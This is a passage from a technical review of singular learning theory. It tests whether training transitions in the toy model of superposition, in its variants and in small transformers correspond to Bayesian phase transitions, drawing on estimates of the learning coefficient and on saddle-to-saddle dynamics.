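Runs may still reach the hexagon without stopping at a pentagon. For example, a posterior sample at n = 100 can have six long columns, and training from it could settle directly into a hexagon. Such a run would not add to the list of transitions, because it would not have moved from one critical point to another. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of their 400 runs ended at a hexagon, or how the endpoints were distributed, so the second experiment gives no rate to compare with the posterior's 99.9%.

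Such a rate would apply only to this setup. Both experiments used plain SGD on a model with six features and two dimensions, and the paper reports one learning rate and one batch size. Neither started from small random weights, as training usually does. From such a start, all six outputs might still respond to their inputs while the columns grow, and the hexagon could be much easier to reach than from a square that already contains features with no gradient.

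## Does a Bayesian transition stand behind each change seen in training?

In the six-feature model, the posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon as data accumulate, but no pictured training run shows this transition. The two kinds of transition therefore do not match one for one. Chen and colleagues propose a weaker, one-way relation, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which every dynamical transition has a Bayesian transition between the same two phases, its "antecedent", at some sample size. The toy model results are consistent with this hypothesis, but almost any results would have been. The way gradient descent leaves saddles also explains most of these results without reference to a posterior.

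### Why the hypothesis is not a theorem

SGD and the posterior both spend their time near critical points, but the hypothesis is about how they move from one to another. Unlike the posterior, SGD has to follow a path through neighbouring parameters.

In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet called the match between theory and Bayesian transitions in toy models quite solid. He found the relation between the posterior and SGD very tricky and did not expect anyone to resolve it soon. Two years later, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists that relation as an open problem.

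In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker make partial progress on where SGD ends up. They model late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that its local steady state, if there is one, is effectively a tempered posterior (one that gives the loss a different weight) adjusted for how accessible each region is. In the toy model that adjustment would have to be very large, because SGD cannot revive a feature that gets no gradient. The result also describes long-run behaviour, so it does not show whether a particular jump has a Bayesian antecedent.

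The free energy formula applies to a region whose lowest-loss point is the critical point, but six of the eight observed transitions start at saddles, and every neighbourhood of a saddle contains points with lower loss. As n grows, more of the neighbourhood's posterior weight comes from its edge, so its free energy depends on where one draws the edge. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* restates the hypothesis for plateaus around local minima. This version covers only two of the eight transitions, from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon and from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon.

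### The crossover for each transition

If we set this difficulty aside and ignore the constant terms, whether a dynamical transition has an antecedent depends only on λ, because the loss always falls. There is a crossover if λ rises and none if it falls or stays the same. (Strictly, λ has to rise by more than 2.7 times the drop in loss, because n/log n, which equals Δλ/|ΔL| at the crossover, is never smaller than 2.7 for n above 1. For these transitions that minimum is at most 0.13.)

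Chen and colleagues plotted the free energies for all eight transitions, including the prior's contribution to the constants. The table gives the critical sample sizes calculated from their inputs. The error is the combined standard deviation of the two estimates of λ.

| Transition | ΔL | Δλ | Error in Δλ | Critical n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | −0.0486 | 0.07 | 1.25 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | −0.0486 | 0.20 | 1.26 | 23 |
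| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | −0.0486 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | −0.0486 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | −0.0486 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 190 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | −0.0486 | 1.90 | 0.65 | 222 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | −0.0354 | 2 | 1.75 | 380 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | −0.0069 | 1.5 | none (exact) | 1,600 |

Putting the factor of one half back into the likelihood would roughly double every critical n.

Chen and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive for the transitions with critical sizes of 14 and 23. In both, the rise in λ̂ is far smaller than the standard deviation. Adding one standard deviation to Δλ would move the critical sizes to about 145 and 160, and subtracting one would make the new phase favoured from n = 2 onwards. The standard error of a mean over several chains is smaller, perhaps a third of the standard deviation, but both rises are smaller than that too.

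For the move from the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon, the rise of 0.07 is also below the minimum of 0.13, so the crossover exists only because of the prior. The new polygon has one more column of length 1, which adds a penalty of about 0.5 under a standard normal prior. If the prior had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, this penalty would shrink to 0.03 and the crossover would disappear. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in general, changing the prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition. Plain SGD has no prior, so in such cases whether a dynamical transition has a Bayesian antecedent depends on a choice that has no effect on training.

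Chen and colleagues get the figure of 380 for the move from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon in a worked example, where they round the difference between the two estimates of λ to 2. With the pentagon's exact λ, the difference (Δλ) is 1.24 and the crossover is at about n = 237.

When the 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon at about n = 1,600, the hexagon has more than 100 million times the posterior weight of either. The antecedent is therefore a swap between two phases with almost no posterior weight, and no practical sampler would detect it. Chen and colleagues distinguish a "global" transition, in which the leading phase changes, from a "local" one, in which any two phases swap places, and the hypothesis requires only a local transition.

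None of the eight antecedents is global. With the published inputs, the leading phase is at first the square with four minuses. It then changes to the 4⁻⁻-gon at about n = 75, the 4⁻-gon at 120, the plain square at 240, the pentagon at 260 and the hexagon at 600. None of these five changes is on the list of dynamical transitions. Exact values of λ for the minima give a different sequence, but none of its steps is on the list either. This is because the leading phases are all minima, and gradient descent usually stays at a minimum even though the posterior can shift away from it as n grows.

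The critical sample size also doesn't correspond to anything in the training run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* takes n to be the amount of data that training has used so far, for agents that collect fresh experience at every step. If n is defined this way in the toy model, SGD, which uses 20 inputs per step, would pass n = 380 after 19 of its 225,000 steps. The transitions happen hundreds or thousands of epochs later, long after the run has used its whole dataset.

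One could instead take n to be the size of the dataset, which is 1,000. The post *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, which explains the paper for a wider audience, gives as a general expectation that dynamical transitions lower the free energy. At n = 1,000, the move from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon raises the free energy by about 3.4, so SGD moves to a phase with about a thirtieth of the pentagon's posterior weight. This is consistent with the hypothesis only because the hypothesis does not specify the sample size at which the antecedent should occur.

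### How hard was the test?

Passing a test is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if the test would probably have failed had the hypothesis been false. A change passed this test if λ̂ rose as the loss fell, and in 151 of the 153 pairs of listed polygons, the one with the lower loss has the higher λ̂. Eight pairs picked at random would therefore all pass about 90% of the time.

The constants make the test even easier to pass. In all 153 pairs, the polygon with the lower loss is farther from the origin, so the prior favours the other one. With the constants included, the crossover equation has a solution for every pair, even the two in which λ̂ falls. The only possible bad result was a crossover at an n too small to trust, which Chen and colleagues count as inconclusive.

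*Growth and Form* draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that because training often skips polygons with intermediate losses, something besides the need to lower the loss must restrict the moves, and it proposes that complexity must also rise. But that rule excludes only two of the 153 pairs, so it cannot explain why just eight occur. The test is so easy to pass because high-loss polygons tend to have low complexity, which the post itself lists as a fact specific to this model. Features with a positive bias replace switched-off vertices, which better explains the moves between squares.

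The post also derives a second prediction, that the drop in loss per unit increase in λ should get smaller with each transition in a run. This follows only if the transitions occur in the same order in training as they do with growing n, which the hypothesis does not require. All four comparisons we can make from the data agree with the prediction, though some only narrowly. Between squares the loss always drops by the same amount, so the prediction is that λ̂ rises more at the later step. It rises by 0.20 and then 0.90 in one chain, and by 0.80 and then 1.90 in another. In the run from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon and then the pentagon, the drops per unit of λ are 0.0292 and then 0.0286 if we use the pentagon's exact λ.

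A harder test uses the exact values of λ that the volume definition gives for the ten listed polygons that are minima. In 39 of their 45 pairs, the lower-loss polygon has the higher λ, and three pairs are ties. In the other three, λ falls in the move to the pentagon from each of the three squares with all vertices on. The move from the 4⁺-gon, one of these squares, is the most common transition in the pictured runs.

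This is the closest the toy model comes to a counterexample. With λ falling by 1 and the published constant, the formula puts the crossover to the pentagon at about n = 4, which is too small for the formula to be meaningful. A larger constant could restore a real crossover, near n = 40 if it favoured the square by 5 and near n = 140 if it favoured the square by 10. Errors of this size are possible, since the neglected terms came to more than 7 for the pentagon and hexagon.

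A clear counterexample would be a transition in training to a phase that has more posterior probability than the old one at every sample size where the two can be told apart. One could look for this here by sampling the posterior at values of n from about 50 to 400 and comparing the weight near the 4⁺-gon with the weight near the pentagon. The two phases are hard to separate in this range because the barrier between them is at most about 0.002 in loss, so at n = 237 the factor exp(−nL) drops by less than 40% across it. The low barrier may itself be a reason not to treat them as distinct phases at the sample sizes where the more probable phase is supposed to change.

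### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

There is an older explanation for why complexity rises in steps during training, and it involves only the gradient. The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has to learn multiplication by s. Suppose both weights start at the same small value u. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes u at the rate

du/dt = u(s − u²)

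The point u = 0 is a saddle. Near it, u grows like exp(st), so u takes 4.6/s units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. That is 1.15 units for s = 4 and 4.6 for s = 1.

A deep linear network behaves like many such pairs side by side, one for each singular value of the matrix it must learn. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. When its weights start small, the network learns the direction with the largest singular value first. It then stays near a saddle where the remaining directions are still close to zero, before learning the next. The rank of the learned matrix, which counts the directions in use, increases by one each time. A higher rank means a higher λ in these networks, so a plot of λ̂ against time would rise in steps whether or not the posterior played any role.

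Chen and colleagues cite this literature and suggest that the free energy could provide a theoretical basis for it. They also note that when the toy model has no ReLU and its features differ in importance, it reduces to principal component analysis, a classical problem of this kind.

Researchers have extended the account to nonlinear networks, mostly in restricted settings. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) studied targets that depend on only a few of the d input coordinates. They define the "leap" of a target, which is roughly the largest number of new coordinates the network must learn at once. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one coordinate, while x₁x₂ alone has a leap of 2. They conjecture that training time grows like d raised to the leap, or d² if the leap is smaller than 2. For two-layer networks and a class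 of targets, they prove a version of this in which SGD moves from saddle to saddle as the network learns the coordinates.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) presents a framework that also covers convolutional and attention-based networks. In this framework, a solution is simple if a few hidden units can express it, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. The corresponding count in the toy model would be the number of represented features, which rises by one in each transition except the last (from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon).

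For deeper nonlinear networks, the theory covers little beyond the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the best direction for leaving the origin is close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so it is at least twice as large in layer 16. The paper only suggests that further saddles follow. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

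Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first escape takes for smooth activation functions. The time depends on how many layers start at a small scale ε. With one such layer, it hardly depends on ε. With two, it grows like log(1/ε), and with r ≥ 3, like 1/ε^(r−2). In each case the time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between input and target. They also find that when the network has a single output, all the features of the target start to grow together. Leaving a saddle therefore does not always add one feature at a time, so complexity need not rise in simple steps.

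In the toy model, this account works well for the six transitions between squares, which start at saddles, and for the runs that stop at minima. It is less complete for the moves from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon and from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, which start at minima of the population loss.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts predict the same order of events in deep linear networks, so these networks are a poor place to compare them. Murfet said in the AXRP interview that the posterior's movement through solutions of increasing complexity is exactly what happens in these networks, but that the theory for SGD is incomplete even in this case.

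If the inputs vary equally in all directions, leaving out a direction with singular value s raises the loss by s²/2. If each direction also adds about the same amount to λ, the critical sample size grows slightly faster than 1/s², while the waiting time in training grows only like 1/s. Halving a singular value should therefore double the wait in training but more than quadruple the critical sample size.

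The starting point affects how training proceeds but not the Bayesian posterior. Given how fast displacements grow near the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, reducing the initial noise from 0.01 to 0.001 should lengthen the plateau by up to 1,150 epochs, unless randomness in the batches displaces the parameters sooner.

Changing the optimiser should have a similar effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent on deep linear networks with spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the Muon optimiser that gives every direction of the gradient equal strength. Spectral descent does not pass near the saddles or learn the solution one component at a time. The loss, the data and the posterior are the same for both methods, so the posterior cannot explain why only one of them learns in stages. This shows that an antecedent is not enough to produce a dynamical transition. The result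 is consistent with the antecedent hypothesis, which applies only to runs that have transitions.

The Bayesian account is most useful for explaining the effect of the amount of data, because saddle dynamics gives no reason for the preferred solution to change with n. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest two-part description, made up of a model and the data encoded using that model. A more complex feature is worth learning once there are enough data that using it shortens the encoded data by more than the length of the feature's own description. This trade-off has the same form as the one between nL and λ log n. They found that, as the amount of data grew, networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as the best such compressor.

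This is evidence that the amount of data can determine which solution training reaches, but the transitions are between networks trained on different amounts of data, not within a single run. To test the same effect in the toy model, one could train from the same starting points on datasets of, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 inputs and compare the final polygons. Chen and colleagues trained only on datasets of 1,000 inputs.

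### Can free energy predict when a transition happens?

Lakkapragada tested the more ambitious idea that the change in free energy determines how long a transition takes. The idea is based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. In Lakkapragada's version, the logarithm of the transition time is linear in ΔF, the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it.

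For the toy model, Lakkapragada trained 60 networks for 4,500 iterations each and estimated λ at 100 checkpoints per run. He defined a transition as any stretch of the smoothed loss curve that accounted for at least 10% of the run's total drop in loss. The fitted line sloped upwards, but a cruder detection method without smoothing gave a downward slope. The transition times also fell into three separate clusters, which he suspects are partly a product of the detection method. He judged the experiment inconclusive.

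Lakkapragada also tested the idea on networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. Such networks often "grok", meaning that they first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. Of 500 runs, 168 grokked. The line for these runs sloped downwards but fitted the data poorly, and he counts this as consistent with the hypothesis. The support would be weak even if the fit were good, because the equation as printed gives an upward slope if its temperature-like constant is positive.

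The analogy may also use the wrong quantity. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the energy difference between them. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work. The transitions between squares in the six-feature model have no barrier to estimate because they start at saddles, and the drop in loss is the same for all six. How long they take should depend on how steeply the loss curves downwards at the saddle and how far from it the run starts. A fairer test would measure both and check whether adding the free energy difference better predicts how long the transitions take.

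## Does the pattern hold in other versions of the toy model?

The results so far come from a model with two hidden dimensions, equally important features, and exactly one active feature per input, trained with plain SGD. Chen and colleagues varied only the number of features, sampling the posterior for four and five features and searching for larger polygons. Other researchers have dropped these assumptions and found regular arrangements and abrupt changes in many versions of the model. Few of them estimated λ and none sampled a posterior, so the link between dynamical and Bayesian transitions remains almost untested outside the original setting.

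Most of this work concerns phase transitions in the third sense, a change in the final solution between networks trained at different values of a setting such as sparsity. A change in the data distribution can also shift a posterior, but Chen and colleagues do not study that case.

### Less extreme sparsity

Each of the six features in Chen and colleagues' data is active in one input out of six, although they describe the data as the limit of high sparsity. The data are extreme only in that no two features are ever active together. When features are active independently, as in the original model, high sparsity also makes most inputs all zeros (99.4% of them for six features at 99.9% sparsity). A positive bias causes an error on nearly every one of these all-zero inputs.

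This affects the polygons with pluses. The best constant output for an omitted feature is still its mean, which is (1 − S)/2 at sparsity S and lowers that feature's loss by a fraction 3(1 − S)/4. The reduction is 1/8 when a feature is active one time in six, but only 0.075% at 99.9% sparsity. At that sparsity, the 4-gon, the 4⁺-gon and the 4⁺⁺-gon have almost the same loss, so one could not distinguish them from a loss curve.

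At lower sparsity, features are sometimes active together, and those at opposite corners of the square then cancel. Elhage and colleagues studied this with two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance I of the second, and trained ten networks at each point. The network can represent only one feature, or store both with W = [1, −1].

Let p be the fraction of the time that each feature is active. If the network omits the second feature and outputs its mean, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the loss is p²(1 + I)/6. For I up to 1, the two losses are equal at

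p = 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equally important features, the threshold is 4/7, so superposition has the lower loss when each feature is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 16%. The two loss curves cross at an angle, so the best solution changes abruptly at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt change in their trained networks.

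This boundary depends only on losses. Neubauer and Assis tracked λ̂ during training on less sparse data, but testing the antecedent hypothesis there would also require sampling from the posterior.

### Unequal importance

Squares remain critical points when features differ in importance, because at a square the error of each output is separately stationary, whatever its weight. The pentagon and hexagon depend on a balance between the errors of neighbouring features, so unequal weights distort them into irregular polygons.

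There are also more loss levels when the features differ in importance. Suppose each feature is 0.85 times as important as the one before, starting from 1. A plain square can omit any two of the six features, and its loss now depends on which two, so the single level at 0.111 becomes 15 levels between 0.054 and 0.103. All 15 squares are still flat-bottomed minima, so gradient descent can stop at one that omits the two most important features.

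The hexagon also loses most of its advantage over the pentagon. If the polygons stayed regular, its loss would be 0.0333, compared with 0.0344 for a pentagon that omits the least important feature. With Δλ still at 1.5 and no constant terms, the crossover between the two would move from about 445 data points to about 13,000. The 5⁺-gon would have a lower loss than either, at 0.0313. Distortion will lower all three losses, so these figures show only that the ranking could easily change.

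Elhage and colleagues observed such distortions with five features in two dimensions when they varied the frequency of one feature. The other columns moved away from that feature when it was more frequent and towards it when it was less frequent. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed to a square that left it out. Comparing the losses of the regular polygons gives a rough limit for this change. With one active feature at a time, the regular pentagon has the lower loss until the rarer feature is only about a fifth as frequent as the others, and distortion can only extend the pentagon's advantage.

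### Adam instead of SGD

In one published run, λ̂ fell, whereas it rises in the staircases. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, trained a model with six features and two dimensions at 99.9% sparsity, with importance falling by a factor of 0.85 from each feature to the next. They trained for 20,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They place the main transition near step 250. By then, the loss had fallen from 0.0013 to 0.00082 and λ̂ from 0.243 to 0.075.

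One problem with this comparison is that the first measurement is at the initial weights, before any plateau, so the change is not a move between two critical points. Step 250 does not look like a plateau either. If the loss sums over features and the most important one has weight 1, a network that outputs zero has a loss of about 0.0014, and a square with the four most important features has a loss of about 0.0003. The loss at step 250 is about halfway between these values, so the network was probably still learning. The measured loss may also be noisy, since 1,000 inputs contain only about six active features. Away from a critical point, the random walk behind λ̂ drifts downhill, which lowers the estimate. If the slope is steeper at step 250 than at the start, that alone could make λ̂ fall.

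The estimator is a more serious problem. Both values are below 0.5, the contribution of a single curved direction, whereas the pentagon has a λ of 7. Rare features make the loss very flat. A feature active once in 1,000 inputs gives the loss 1/167 of the curvature of one active once in six. If nβ is 150 and the pull γ is 300, the strength Shirodkar and Narayanan used for several other problems, a direction with a curvature of 1 in the original data would contribute about 0.0015 to λ̂ instead of 0.5. Their table of calibrated settings does not include the toy model, so the actual figure is unknown. But when the pull is this dominant, λ̂ is proportional to the total curvature rather than the number of curved directions.

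In their checks, the estimates depended heavily on the sampler settings. For a family of deep linear networks with an exact λ of 200 in most cases, they obtained estimates between 3.7 and 6.7. Recalibrating the sampler for each network made the estimates roughly 100 times smaller. They attribute the gap to the difference between the local λ at the trained weights and the global λ. This cannot be the full explanation, because the global λ is the smallest of the local values over all optimal parameters, so a correct local value could not be lower. On a second family of linear networks, they tuned the settings, including γ = 5, to match the known answers, and the estimates averaged 99% of the exact values.

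The smallest singular value of the hidden activations rose from 0.30 to 2.39, as it would if columns were growing in both dimensions. This suggests that the network was using more of its capacity, so the fall in λ̂ is weak evidence against the staircases. That fall also comes from a single run that differs from the original in optimiser, importance and sparsity, so it could not show which of these mattered.

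A better test would be to train the model with SGD and with Adam on the same data, then compare λ̂ on successive plateaus using fixed sampler settings. Lakkapragada recorded estimates of λ̂ during training that could show how often it falls at a transition, but for this model he reported only the changes in free energy. Adam might shorten the plateaus at saddles, because it enlarges steps where gradients are small. It would not switch a feature back on, because the gradient of a switched-off feature is exactly zero.

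### More than two dimensions

The closed formula for the loss holds in any number of dimensions, but the published list of polygons and their learning coefficients covers only two. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured what share of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the column Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each vertex of a regular pentagon has 2/5. As the sparsity varied, the shares clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (opposite pair), 2/5 (pentagon) and 3/8 (square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The features had split into small groups in perpendicular subspaces. Polygons therefore still appear in larger models, but as parts of a larger arrangement that also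 contains solid shapes.

Two dimensions are also unusually difficult for gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues had to fit each two-dimensional model several times and keep the best result, and they found three dimensions much easier. Gradient descent may therefore get stuck at a high-loss square less often in larger models.

In a model with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, Bayesian transitions should occur at much larger sample sizes. Negative biases can leave an omitted feature's column free to move, as in the pentagon. Representing that feature then fixes r + 1 parameters and raises λ by (r + 1)/2, which is 1.5 in two dimensions and 15.5 in 30. With 400 features and one active at a time, representing one more lowers the loss by at most about 1/1,200. If we ignore the constant terms, the posterior starts to favor representing the extra feature at about 230,000 data points or later.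 Checking this would mean sampling a posterior over 12,400 parameters instead of 18.

Guo and colleagues studied how the trained solution depends on the number of dimensions, the average number of active features, and how unequal the features' frequencies are. They examined the weights after 30,000 training steps. Their order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases, is the effective fraction of features that the network represents:

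(Σ sᵢ²)² / (c Σ sᵢ⁴)

Here sᵢ is the length of column i and c is the number of features. If k columns have the same length and the rest are zero, the expression equals k/c, so a value of 1 means full representation.

The fraction reaches 1 when the number of dimensions is of order E log(c/E), where E is the average number of active features. For E = 50 and c = 10,000, this is 265 times a constant of order one. The reason is again a trade-off between two errors. Omitting a feature adds an error proportional to E/c, regardless of the number of dimensions. Representing it adds an error proportional to E² log(c/E)/(rc), because interference grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the number of dimensions. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get columns first, and full representation requires more dimensions.

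This transition is continuous, unlike the abrupt changes in the phase diagrams for two features. The two findings are compatible because one of 10,000 features can switch suddenly while the fraction hardly changes.

Above the transition, the loss falls roughly as 1/r. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports nearly the same law for models that represent all 10,240 features, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. Neither paper estimates λ or follows individual jumps during training.

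Staircases may be hard to see at this scale. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to imitate a teacher. Without superposition, the student learned features one after another, and how the loss fell depended on the data. With a superposition bottleneck, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, regardless of the data's statistics. If such smooth curves consist of many small jumps, as Elhage and colleagues suspected, the loss alone would not show them.

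### The amount of data

The closest counterpart in trained networks to a transition in n is in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the toy model on datasets of different sizes, with 10,000 features, two dimensions and 99.9% sparsity, so each input had about ten active features. They rescaled every input to length 1 and trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Each of the 50,000 updates used the whole dataset.

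With few training examples, the columns of W looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the T examples formed a regular T-gon. The network had stored individual examples as if they were features. With many examples, it stored five features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. In between, the arrangement was hard to interpret and the error on new data peaked. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same three regimes at different dataset sizes in a replication published with the paper.

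| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of examples breaks down | about 700 examples | about 100 |
| Storage of features begins | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Highest test loss in between | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a replication with a tenth as many features and less sparse data. He also saw the test loss peak between the two regimes. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences between their results.

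Jermyn then tested what determines the dataset size at which networks begin to store features. It depended on the sparsity but not on the strength of the weight shrinkage. For two dimensions, the shift came when each feature appeared about ten times in the dataset. A network can also store both examples and features. When he repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored four features and, in place of a fifth, the repeated example.

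Part of the middle regime came from poor optimisation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried several learning rates and found solutions that memorised the data and had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. These solutions first stored single examples and later clusters of similar ones. Beyond about 500,000 examples, storing features gave a lower training loss. The earlier networks had switched away from memorising at a dataset size 25 to 100 times smaller, even though a memorising solution with lower training loss still existed.

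A Bayesian account could explain this early switch if the feature-storing solutions occupy a much larger volume of parameter space. This is plausible because a polygon with thousands of vertices requires very precise weights. But none of these studies estimated λ or compared volumes, and there appears to be no published estimate for this transition. The crossover at 500,000 depends only on which solution has the lowest training loss, not on volume.

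Estimating λ would not be enough to predict the switch between storing examples and storing features. The pentagon and the hexagon are fixed critical points of the population loss, and more data only changes their relative weights in the posterior. A memorising solution is different for every dataset, and its low training loss does not carry over to new inputs. The approximation nL + λ log n uses the population loss, so it does not describe such a solution. A direct comparison would have to sample the posterior using the actual training loss and measure what share of the samples store examples and what share store features.

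## What do the results show about real networks?

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in transformers, in networks that learn modular addition, and in a reinforcement-learning agent. In all of them, training goes through stages and λ̂ changes along the way, but in several stages λ̂ falls where we would expect a rise based on the toy model. None of these studies sampled the posterior of a whole network to look for a Bayesian transition, so the toy model is still the only one of these systems in which anyone has observed such a transition directly.

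### What larger networks lack

| The toy model has | Researchers use instead | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| a closed formula for the loss | an average over a finite sample | no proof that a point is critical, and no way to separate very close loss levels |
| a list of critical points | saved checkpoints, and plateaus in the training curves | no knowledge of the solutions that training passed over |
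| exact λ for some polygons | λ̂ from a noisy random walk | no check on the size of the errors |
| a posterior that a sampler can explore | the free energy formula with estimated inputs | no independent test of the formula |
| polygons that one can see | scores for behaviours and structures chosen by the researchers | no assurance that nothing else changed |

The missing posterior matters most. Chen and colleagues had only 18 parameters to sample, and their chains still stopped mixing at n = 4,000. The transformers discussed below have between 50,000 and 3 million parameters. For networks of this size, the free energy formula is the only guide to how the posterior behaves, and its errors probably grow with the size of the network. For a direction with second derivative h, the formula adds ½ log n, whereas the quadratic approximation adds ½ log(nh/2π). With a million data points and h = 0.001,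 the formula adds 6.9 and the quadratic approximation adds 2.5. The pentagon and hexagon differ by three such directions, but two solutions of a large network may differ by hundreds.

Without a list of critical points, it is also hard to judge how much a result proves. In the toy model, we could count the pairs of polygons and see that opposing staircases were almost bound to appear, but nobody can do this count for a language model.

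### Transformers that learn in stages

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads carry information between positions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ̂ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned in-context regression. It read pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and had to predict the output for the next input. The rule was new in every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the earlier pairs.

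Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of λ̂ and drew a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages per run. They looked for changes in behaviour and structure, and found them in the first four stages of each run. By step 900, the language model had learned which token tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. By step 17,000, it had built a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text. The regression model first learned to predict zero, the best guess for a network that ignores the pairs, and then learned to infer the rule. In its third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds.

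In the regression model, λ̂ rose between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while the network was learning to use the context, and then fell until step 320,000. In the language model, λ̂ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the first heads of the pattern-continuing circuit formed. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the fall in the regression model comes from weights in its normalisation layers going to zero, which makes the output insensitive to many other parameters. They describe fully explaining the stages where λ̂ falls as an open problem.

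Loss and λ̂ both fall in the regression model's third and fourth stages. Taken at face value, these stages are changes without a Bayesian antecedent, but they may not be dynamical transitions in the required sense, because the stage boundaries are plateaus in λ̂ and nobody has shown that the network is near a critical point of the loss there. The random walk used to estimate λ̂ also needed a strong pull towards its starting point. For the regression model, this pull was as strong as the weight on the loss, so a direction with a second derivative of 1 contributed 1/4 to λ̂ instead of 1/2.

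Even so, λ̂ measured more than curvature. From about step 120,000, the standard measures of curvature rose while λ̂ kept falling, and these measures missed three of the four stage boundaries. In the language model, λ̂ also marked changes that are hard to see in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues showed that λ̂ can locate changes in a network, but they assumed the Bayesian picture to motivate their method and did not sample a posterior or calculate a critical sample size.

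### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules, which gives the network two good strategies. It can memorise the list and weight each rule by how well it fits the pairs so far, which gives the lowest possible loss. It can also use ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a linear rule to noisy data, which works whether or not the rule is on the list. The advantage of memorising shrinks as the list gets longer.

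Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 rules, and one on an unlimited supply of rules. Networks trained on at most 128 rules ended close to the memorising strategy, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. To plot these paths, the researchers projected each network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences onto two axes, which captured 27.5% of the variation. The plots serve the same purpose as the drawings of polygons in the toy model.

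Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a changing balance of loss and complexity. When the list is short, memorising should have both a lower loss and a lower λ, so training should go straight to it. When the list is longer, memorising is still more accurate but also more complex, so training should reach ridge regression first and memorise later, and the switch should come later as M grows. Their estimates fit this account. For the networks that memorised, λ̂ rose with M and overtook the value for ridge regression near the list length where the detour began.

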